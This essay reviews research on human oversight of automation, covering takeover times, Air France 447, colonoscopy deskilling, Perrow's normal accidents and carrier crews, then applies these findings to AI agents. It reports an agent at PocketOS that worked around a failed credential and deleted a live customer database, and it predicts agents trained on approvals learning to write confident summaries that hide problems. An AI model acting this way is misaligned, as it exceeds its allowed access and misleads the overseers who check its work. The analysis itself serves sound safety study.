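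*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver who has been steering for the past ten minutes already has it, but one who has been looking at a phone while the car steered itself has to build it while an alarm sounds. People who have been watching automation, or ignoring it, are slower to notice that something is wrong and worse at taking over than people who were doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*.

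In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how people take over when automation fails. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and the researchers varied how much control people kept. After the system failed, people took longer to make decisions where they had less situation awareness. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working on the problem to passively receiving answers. If so, showing an operator more information won't fully solve the problem, because people take in less of what they aren't using.

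Another remedy is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation, in which the person and the computer share a task, as a way to keep operators involved. Sharing tasks with an AI agent in this way would give up some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the best-known account of why takeovers go badly, predates these experiments and is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that because designers consider people unreliable, they automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

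Both tasks depend on skills that operators used to maintain by doing the routine work. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Without practice, the expert becomes more like the beginner. If the readings swing after an out-of-practice operator takes over, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was misjudged. People usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

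Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but operators who have to take over in an emergency don't have that time.

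Ironically, a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. When the automation can no longer compensate, the operator takes over a problem that is already severe. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

Her paper is an argument with few measurements. The argument applies well to coding agents, because a developer who no longer writes routine code still has to deal with the bugs the agent couldn't fix. But how fast skills fade, and how much that matters when a person has to take over, are empirical questions.

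### How long drivers take

The most thorough measurements of takeovers come from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators, that measured the time between an alert or hazard and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), the average across those studies was 2.72 seconds, but the reported means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

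Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert included a sound or vibration, and when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something else. Some of the variation reflects choice rather than ability. In the study with the longest average takeover time, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

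Some drivers also take far longer than average. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers in simulations needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when nothing critical was happening. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but more than 850 metres in 25.7 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020) add in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers, so a designer who plans for the average driver overlooks the people most likely to crash.

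Drivers can have their hands back on the wheel before they are able to drive steadily. Liang and colleagues distinguish physical readiness, such as having hands on the wheel, from the first deliberate input, which researchers often define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. The time drivers take to become physically ready changes little between situations, perhaps because it is close to a reflex. The time to the first deliberate input varies much more, and even then the driver may not have steady control. In *Transition to manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. They drove more steadily when the handover came at a predictable time.

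On real roads, the danger often grows after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied recordings from cars with driver assistance, whose drivers are supposed to watch the road throughout. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated how soon the two would collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these takeovers, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

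This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. The gap was already closing, brakes take time to work, and nobody knows what the assistance would have done if it had stayed on. In most takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to act before the system disengaged, so they had probably already noticed the problem. A driver reading a phone would be less prepared to take over.

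UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let drivers stop watching the road under certain conditions. Normally, the car must keep driving for at least ten seconds after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. Ten seconds is slightly more than most experiments suggest. Liang and colleagues used the time budgets recommended in earlier studies to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds plus a margin of 6 seconds. But the drivers Merat and colleagues studied needed much longer than ten seconds to steer steadily. The automatic stop doesn't protect a driver who responds quickly but badly.

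Earlier warnings aren't always better, because drivers may take an early alert for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car estimate how long this driver will need to take over in this situation and add a margin. That seems sensible, but it requires the car to assess the driver's state of mind, and the sensors for this are still at an early stage.

### Air France 447

Even several minutes may not be enough if people misunderstand what is happening. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand, at night and at high altitude.

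The aircraft was still flying normally, and would probably have kept flying if the crew had held its attitude and engine power steady. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

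The probes were working again within about a minute, and a stall warning sounded continuously for nearly a minute. French investigators concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. The warning later became misleading, because it stopped when the measured airspeed was too low for the system to accept as valid and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The crew faced the difficulty Bainbridge had described of not knowing whether the instruments or their own actions were at fault.

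The accident is weak evidence that automation erodes pilots' skills, although people often cite it as proof. The investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, so they may never have had the skill they needed.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

To show that people lose a skill by using a machine, researchers have to measure how the same people perform without it, both before and after they start using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues did this at four Polish centres for *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

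The study counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

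The doctors may have become worse, but the circumstances had also changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment didn't capture. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI looks useful in randomised trials partly because using it makes doctors worse when they work without it. But something unrelated to AI could also have lowered detection in both groups.

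A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

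| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | AI period, AI off | AI period, AI on | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% | not measured |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | not measured | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | not measured | 39.5% | 36.3% |

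The two results may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would look more like a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused. Three months is a short time for the Polish doctors, who averaged almost 28 years' experience, to forget how to search a bowel, especially as they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI.

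The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. The result is also an average over many examinations done without the AI, but an operator whose agent fails has to perform well on the first attempt, when a lapse of attention does as much harm as a lost skill.

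The Polish researchers have since described their study as "hypothesis-generating", in reply to letters about it. That seems the right weight to give it.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extends it, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent, a person needs critical judgement, situation awareness and knowledge of the field. Heavy use of AI gives people fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives or solve problems themselves, so these abilities weaken, and newcomers may never develop them. Meanwhile, agents produce more material to check and take actions with greater consequences.

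They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate or train AI systems. If tired reviewers approve anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for writing summaries that way, which would make problems even harder for reviewers to notice.

The steps are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns chatbots, essay writing or people's own reports of how coding agents affect them, rather than measurements of overseers' ability over time. The feedback loop is a prediction, and it depends on developers treating approval as a sign of good work without checking it against anything else.

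Their slogan also combines two problems. A reviewer who stops reading after 50 prompts is tired or bored and may recover by the next morning, but someone who hasn't debugged a program for two years may have lost an ability that rest won't restore. The approval experiments show something like the first problem, while Bainbridge's argument about takeovers mainly concerns the second.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference will make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it.

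### Skills people can afford to lose

A stronger objection is that some skills aren't worth keeping. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots growths, doctors can shift attention from spotting them to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. Van de Sande and colleagues think the change becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the automation is missing, impaired or misleading.

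Bainbridge partly agreed. She wrote that the system should shut a process down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap, so nobody needs to take over. When a failure develops within seconds, a person can't help, so a reliable automatic response is essential. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

The need for takeover skills therefore depends a great deal on what happens when the automation stops. A coding agent working on an isolated copy of a program can stop, and the developer can return to the problem the next day. But an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a hospital has to keep treating patients when its scheduling agent fails. Rebuilding PocketOS's lost bookings by hand would have been much harder for someone who didn't know how the business worked.

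A safe stop also helps only if something triggers it. If an agent is wrong but appears to be working normally, no alert sounds, so somebody has to know the work well enough to notice the error. An organisation may therefore be able to let its staff lose their speed at doing a task by hand, but not their ability to recognise when it has gone wrong. These skills are hard to separate, because people learn what a good result looks like partly by doing the work themselves.

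### Practice without the machine

Practice is the obvious way to keep a skill that people still need. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off, and recording separately how well staff perform with and without it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes that institutions require such practice rather than leave it to individuals.

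Mitchell and colleagues add rotation between assisted and unassisted work, enforced breaks, and planted errors that show when a reviewer has stopped noticing mistakes. A reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or retrain. These measures are more useful if managers know which problem they are trying to fix, since a break helps a tired reviewer but doesn't teach anyone to debug.

There is little direct evidence that any of this preserves the ability to take over from an AI system. Zhang and colleagues' finding that drivers react faster after an earlier takeover is encouraging, but they measured speed within a single experiment, not the quality of driving months later. The Polish study is discouraging for rotation, if its result is real. The centres were in effect already rotating, since they used the AI on some days and not others, and the doctors still found fewer adenomas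 without it. Longer periods without AI might work better. The Norwegian doctors did as well as before once they had stopped using AI altogether, but nobody measured their unaided work while they were using it, so it is unclear whether they had lost any skill.

Practising without AI also has drawbacks. A developer who fixes a bug by hand loses an hour, but an endoscopist who practises without AI is examining a patient who might have benefited from it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Even if the true gain is smaller, it is a reason to do some of the practice on recorded examinations or simulators.

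Teams that use AI agents would probably benefit most from practising the tasks they would face in a real failure. They could stop an agent halfway through a job, work out what it had changed, withdraw its credentials and restore a backup, without asking another agent for help. Managers should record whether people made the right diagnosis as well as how long they took, because the crew of Air France 447 acted within seconds but didn't correctly diagnose the problem. Some drills should be unannounced, since the drivers in the simulator did better when they knew when the handover was coming.

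No drill can cover a fault nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching operators general problem-solving strategies rather than fixed responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then expect them to supply intelligence. She also pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice from real failures.

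## When accidents become normal

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually produce faults that nobody has thought of, however hard people try to prevent them. He developed the idea from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, about which he had written a paper for the presidential commission of inquiry.

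In a *component failure accident*, something breaks or someone makes a mistake, and the damage follows in a way that people can understand and could have expected. A dam collapse that floods the valley below is an example, no matter how many people it kills. Perrow counts the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings as components. In a *system accident*, which he also calls a normal accident, two or more failures affect each other in a way that nobody anticipated. Each failure may be small, and each failed component may have a backup.

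Perrow argues that two properties together make a system prone to system accidents. *Interactive complexity* is the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways that people didn't plan and can't easily see. He gives the example of the oil tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck happened to gash the hull where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the warm pump room, thinned, and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions and gave up on that part of the ship because they believed the oil was still giving off explosive gas. The explosions actually came from three empty gas cylinders behind the door, which had burst in the heat.

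Nobody had intended the cargo tank to affect the engine room, but the two were close together. Perrow contrasts such complex interactions with *linear* ones, which happen in an expected order or are at least easy to see. For example, nobody plans for a crane to drop its load on a boiler, but the operator can see the danger beforehand and usually avoids swinging loads over the boiler. Most interactions are linear, even in a nuclear plant.

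The other property, *tight coupling*, means there is no slack between parts, so a change in one quickly forces a change in another. The steps of a tightly coupled process can't wait and must happen in a fixed order, and only one method gives the result. Backups usually help only if someone built them in beforehand. In a loosely coupled process, people can pause, reorder the work or find a substitute on the spot.

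Perrow plots the two properties against each other on a chart with four corners:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams: nobody can contain a breach, but everyone understands it | Nuclear plants: failures combine out of sight and spread quickly |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines: a stoppage is obvious, and the work can wait | Universities: surprises are common, but a colleague can cover for an absent teacher |

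System accidents are mainly a danger in systems that, like nuclear plants, have both complex interactions and tight coupling. These properties can change. According to Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), air traffic control became more loosely coupled once controllers could keep aircraft apart in narrow lanes.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the plant's steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose and opened a relief valve. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept producing heat, as nuclear fuel does after a shutdown. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. An indicator light in the control room suggested that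 the valve was shut, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

The operators then saw the water level rise on a gauge. They had been trained not to let the system overfill, so they cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was losing water, and pockets of steam were pushing the remaining water up past the gauge. Over half of the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

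Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before and one of which was in a newly installed safety device. He thinks operators would have easily handled any of them on its own. Investigators blamed the operators for reducing the cooling, but the operators' training required it, and the designers hadn't realised that steam could make the reading misleading.

The operators' main problem was that they misunderstood the state of the reactor, not that they lacked time. They had two hours, compared with the Patriot crew's one minute, but the extra time didn't correct their mistake. Someone who hadn't spent those hours acting on the first diagnosis had to correct it. This is only one case, but it is a reason to bring in a fresh person during a long failure instead of relying on the one who has been handling it.

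The accident also shows that a tightly coupled system can leave some room to improvise. Two pumps kept the coolant circulating, although neither was built to cool the core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days, until the coolant could circulate naturally.

### Rare, but built in

Perrow calls accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is part of the system, not because they are frequent. He compares them to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." A plant may run for decades before the wrong combination of failures causes an accident.

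Reviewers can't look for these combinations in advance because there are too many. A system with *n* parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 parts form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 parts form 499,500. An engineer who spent five minutes on each pair would need about ten working weeks for the smaller system and more than 20 years for the larger one. Checking pairs would also not be enough to find an accident like Three Mile Island, which took four failures, and 100 parts can form about 3.9 million groups of four.

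This exaggerates the work, since most pairs of parts in a real system never affect each other. But it is hard to know which pairs to skip. Someone reviewing the tanker would probably have skipped the pairing of the cargo tank and the engine room.

Separating parts greatly reduces the number of pairs. If engineers divide 1,000 parts into ten groups of 100, and each group can affect the others only through a single connection, there are 49,500 pairs within the groups and 45 between them, about a tenth of the original total. Adding a safety device to the undivided system increases the number, because the device forms a pair with each of the 1,000 existing parts.

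A catastrophe needs even more coincidences than an accident does. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Accidents, Normal* reports that the US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a catastrophe, because the other conditions were missing. For example, a toxic cloud does far less harm if the wind blows it away from a town. So a plant that has never had a catastrophe may be safe, or it may just have been lucky.

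### Improvise or follow the drill

Complexity and tight coupling also call for opposite kinds of organisation. In a complex system, failures can interact unexpectedly, and the people closest to the machinery are the most likely to work out what is happening, so they need the freedom to depart from the rules. In a tightly coupled system, failures can spread too quickly for each team to experiment, so somebody who can see the whole system has to give orders and everyone else has to carry out a rehearsed response.

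A nuclear plant needs both central control and operators who can use their own judgement. At Three Mile Island, operators made things worse by following their training. But if every operator improvised whenever a reading looked odd, they could easily turn a minor fault into an accident. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time, and found that risky systems tended to err towards central control. He saw no clear solution except to redesign such systems to be simpler and have more slack, which makes them less efficient. Where a system could kill hundreds of people at once, he thought society should redesign it, scale it back sharply or abandon it.

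### What aircraft carriers do

Other researchers looked for organisations that do dangerous work under time pressure and seldom fail, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. The idea is that a well-designed organisation can make up for the weaknesses of the people in it, according to a passage by the political scientist Scott Sagan quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

Aircraft carriers are the best-known case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports observations from US Navy ships, where young crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck. Almost the entire crew changes about every 40 months. The ship has a strict formal chain of command, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck who sees a danger has a duty to stop everything without asking a superior first. The Navy doesn't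 punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong, and often publicly congratulates one who is right.

The crew follows drilled procedures, but anyone can interrupt them, which partly resolves Perrow's dilemma. A junior sailor can stop a landing but can't order one, so it is safer to give many people this authority.

Carriers also rely on people checking each other. Before each landing, crews set four braking engines for the aircraft's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people may be listening as others call out the settings, and experienced listeners react almost at once to anything unusual. By April 1987, the USS Enterprise had handled 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, without a recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had six or seven serious errors in 20 years.

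All this takes spare capacity and practice. Units normally work below their limits so they can take over from one another, and many officers can do several jobs. Rochlin and colleagues found that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher when the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money.

Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, and two colleagues later described the habits that such organisations share. Dietterich (2018) summarises these habits in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. Staff study near misses as well as accidents, and treat a long spell without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They distrust simple explanations. Some of them always keep a detailed picture of current operations, and teams practise improvising together. Decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise, whatever their rank.

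Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that these organisations don't prove Perrow wrong, because they were never in the nuclear plant's corner of the chart. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep wide gaps between aircraft, so they have time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert flights, and its main goal is to launch and land aircraft safely, whereas a company with deadlines has other goals that compete with safety. Perrow's theory is about systems that nobody knows thoroughly, but La Porte and Consolini, two of the high-reliability researchers, had written that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about their work.

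The objection is convincing for air traffic control, where Rochlin and colleagues had already noted that controllers deliberately stay far from the edge. It is less convincing for carriers, since an aircraft short of fuel can't wait long. But carriers are not a clear success either, as Dulac and colleagues note that the accident rate for carrier landings is high compared with many other risky activities. The early studies also looked at units such as flight operations, which, as *Organizing for Reliability* notes, may not represent the whole organisation.

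Dulac and colleagues are equally critical of Perrow's pessimism. They agree with him that backups and safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify a design or separate its parts, none of which requires predicting every accident. Perrow recommended simpler and looser designs too, so the disagreement is about how often people can achieve them at an acceptable cost.

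### Nuclear weapons as a test

Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The military had backups, strict discipline and a strong reason to avoid accidents, so its record should have supported the high-reliability researchers. He examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the early-warning system, the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, and a nuclear alert in 1973.

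During the Cuban missile crisis, a safety measure that linked the alarms of military bases made a harmless event dangerous. A guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off an alarm. At a linked base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

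Sagan concluded that backups, discipline and learning from experience had not made the arsenal safe, partly because political manoeuvring and cover-ups had limited what people learned from such incidents. This weakens the high-reliability case, since an organisation can't learn from near misses that its members hide. But the argument remains unsettled because no American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and the two sides can disagree about whether safeguards or luck prevented one.

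### Is the theory testable?

Sagan's evidence is ambiguous partly because Perrow's theory is hard to refute. Silvast and Kelman (2013) argue in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that a normal accident could still happen however long a system has run safely, and that whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. They would still teach the theory, because people who design and run technology so often behave as if it were false.

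Hopkins (1999) is harsher in *The limits of normal accident theory*, arguing that the theory applies to very few accidents, has ill-defined concepts, appears to be wrong in some crucial respects, and gives policymakers little help.

Bhopal and the Chernobyl nuclear disaster illustrate his complaint about definitions. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that both met Perrow's criteria, but Perrow wrote that neither was truly a system accident, because people had made large mistakes that they could clearly have avoided. If well-informed readers can't agree on how to classify the most famous disasters, counts of system accidents won't mean much.

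One way to avoid this problem is to measure the system instead of classifying the accident. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes how Frederick Wolf did this for petroleum refineries. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes and control points, and estimated the largest number of different states it could be in. Refineries that were both highly complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

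*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) reports a statistically significant link between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases (p = 0.01), based on a sample of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from the chemistry. A manager who cuts spare staff and equipment also cuts the slack that would help people recover from a fault.

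Perrow complained that investigators rarely look at plants with the same faults and no accident, and Wolf's approach avoids this problem. But it supports only part of the theory. A more complicated refinery probably has more valves and joints, and would leak more often even if every leak were an ordinary component failure. Showing that failures interacted in unexpected ways would require studying each accident, which brings back the problem of how to classify them.

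Sammarco tested whether complexity makes a system harder to understand, which is a different step in the argument. He had 32 people carry out tasks on a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting-control system. They rated the more complex version as less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of his 15 measures of the software's structure correlated with the ratings. This fits Perrow's account of why operators get confused, but Sammarco measured people's impressions of a lighting system, not whether complexity led to accidents.

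### Where AI agents belong on the chart

Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy built on his work in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), including a warning that pressure to beat competitors may lead companies to neglect testing. They put the AI models of the time in the same corner of the chart as universities, complex but loosely coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected future AI to move into the corner with nuclear plants.

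Many AI agents have since moved in that direction. How far each has moved depends on how opaque it is, how fast it acts and what it can access.

Opacity mainly increases interactive complexity. Early translation software worked in separate steps, so developers could check each result. Bianchi and colleagues point out that in the neural networks that replaced it, one network does the whole job and those checkpoints are gone. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add that a large model may look like a single component but combines a vast number of components, inputs and human choices. Counting it as one part among 100 would therefore badly understate what reviewers have to consider.

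Speed tightens coupling only when an agent's actions take effect immediately. An agent working on an isolated copy of a program is fast but loosely coupled, since nothing else changes until someone accepts its work. If the same agent can reach a live database, its mistakes affect customers before anyone has read the log. Connecting an agent to a tool can make the system more complex and more tightly coupled, because the tool adds more pairs of parts that can interact and may remove the delay between a mistake and its effects.

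Perrow lists the availability of alternative methods as a sign of loose coupling, because people can work around a failure. That sign fits agents badly, because an agent's workaround may itself be the accident. A broken pump just stops, but agents are good at finding alternative methods. The agent at PocketOS worked around a failed credential and ended up deleting the customer database.

By the strict standard Perrow applied to Bhopal, the PocketOS loss was probably an avoidable accident rather than a system accident. Several small faults did combine, in the token, the backups and the hosting company's API, and nobody at PocketOS had connected them. But engineers have long known that backups shouldn't be stored with the data they protect. Perrow would still have recognised Railway's fix, a 48-hour delay, because it loosened the coupling.

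Kroll and colleagues argue that before most disasters, people knew about the hazards and failed to act because of money, hurry or a culture that discouraged bad news. They include Three Mile Island, where three of the four failures had happened before. Their argument is a useful corrective, because a company could call an accident "normal" to excuse ordinary neglect. But people can know about each fault without knowing what the faults will do together. Kroll and colleagues make this point themselves when they say that benchmarks and robustness tests examine a model as a component and can't establish that the whole system is safe.

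The remedies need the same scrutiny. Bianchi and colleagues propose a confirmation screen between a language model and a car's controls to keep the coupling loose. The screen adds a pause, but the pause provides slack only if someone uses it to think. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Dietterich proposes that people and AI systems work together as a high-reliability organisation. The AI would watch for anomalies in its own behaviour and surroundings, monitor the human team for problems such as overconfidence or inattention, and have the power to halt operations. This power resembles the sailor's authority to stop a landing, and it works best where stopping is safe. A halt delays a coding project by an afternoon, but a halt during surgery could harm the patient. The monitor also adds another part that can fail or interact with the others.

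He also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it can't be reliable. His example is face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events, getting 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches. Staff with time and careful procedures could check every match, but an officer using the same technology on a body-worn camera while facing someone who might be armed wouldn't have time.

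High-reliability methods may also transfer poorly to AI agents, for the reason Dulac and colleagues gave in their criticism of the original studies. Carrier crews work with equipment that they or their senior colleagues know thoroughly, and their routines have developed over decades. AI developers can't fully explain how their models reach decisions. A company may also replace the model every few months, so lessons about how the old one failed may not apply to the new one.

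In other respects, the comparison with nuclear plants makes agents look worse than they are. Most of their mistakes do little harm, and a damaged file is much easier to restore than a melted reactor core. Engineers can also run an agent through the same failure thousands of times in a test environment, which no plant operator could do with a real reactor. But these tests reveal only the interactions that the test environment reproduces, and PocketOS's agent was supposed to be working in a test environment when it deleted the live data.

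## How automated systems set off chains of failure

Tests often miss faults that depend on timing, because these appear only when programs overlap in a particular way. One such fault is a *race*, in which two programs change the same thing and the result depends on which finishes first. Suppose a shop has ten umbrellas and two programs record its sales. Both read the stock as ten. One subtracts a sale of three and writes seven, then the other subtracts a sale of four and writes six. The shop has three umbrellas left but its records show six, although both programs subtracted correctly.

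In a *feedback loop*, programs react to each other's output. Suppose one bookseller's program always charges 30% more than a rival, whose program always charges 1% less than the first. Each round of changes multiplies the price by 1.3 × 0.99, or about 1.29, so a $20 book costs over $1,000 after 16 rounds. Somebody will probably notice in time if the programs adjust once a day, but probably not if they adjust once a second. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and the price keeps rising only because the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1.

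A *backlog* can outlast the fault that caused it. If a system normally uses a share *u* of its capacity, it has only 1 − *u* left for catching up after a stop, so

time to catch up = length of the stop × u / (1 − u).

After a one-hour stop, a system that is normally 50% busy catches up in an hour, but one that is normally 90% busy needs nine. A system may never catch up if requests expire while they wait. In this state, which engineers call *congestive collapse*, the system works on requests that expire before it can finish them, the senders try again, and the queue stays full even after the original fault is gone.

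### The AWS outage of October 2025

A race condition, a backlog and a feedback loop all contributed to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region disrupted Reddit, Snapchat, Venmo and Lloyds Bank, among others, according to Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026).

The fault began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), where they look up a name and get the network addresses of machines that will answer. The set of machines changes constantly, so AWS automated the DNS updates. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, pick up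 the latest plan and apply it to one DNS entry after another. AWS runs the copies in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

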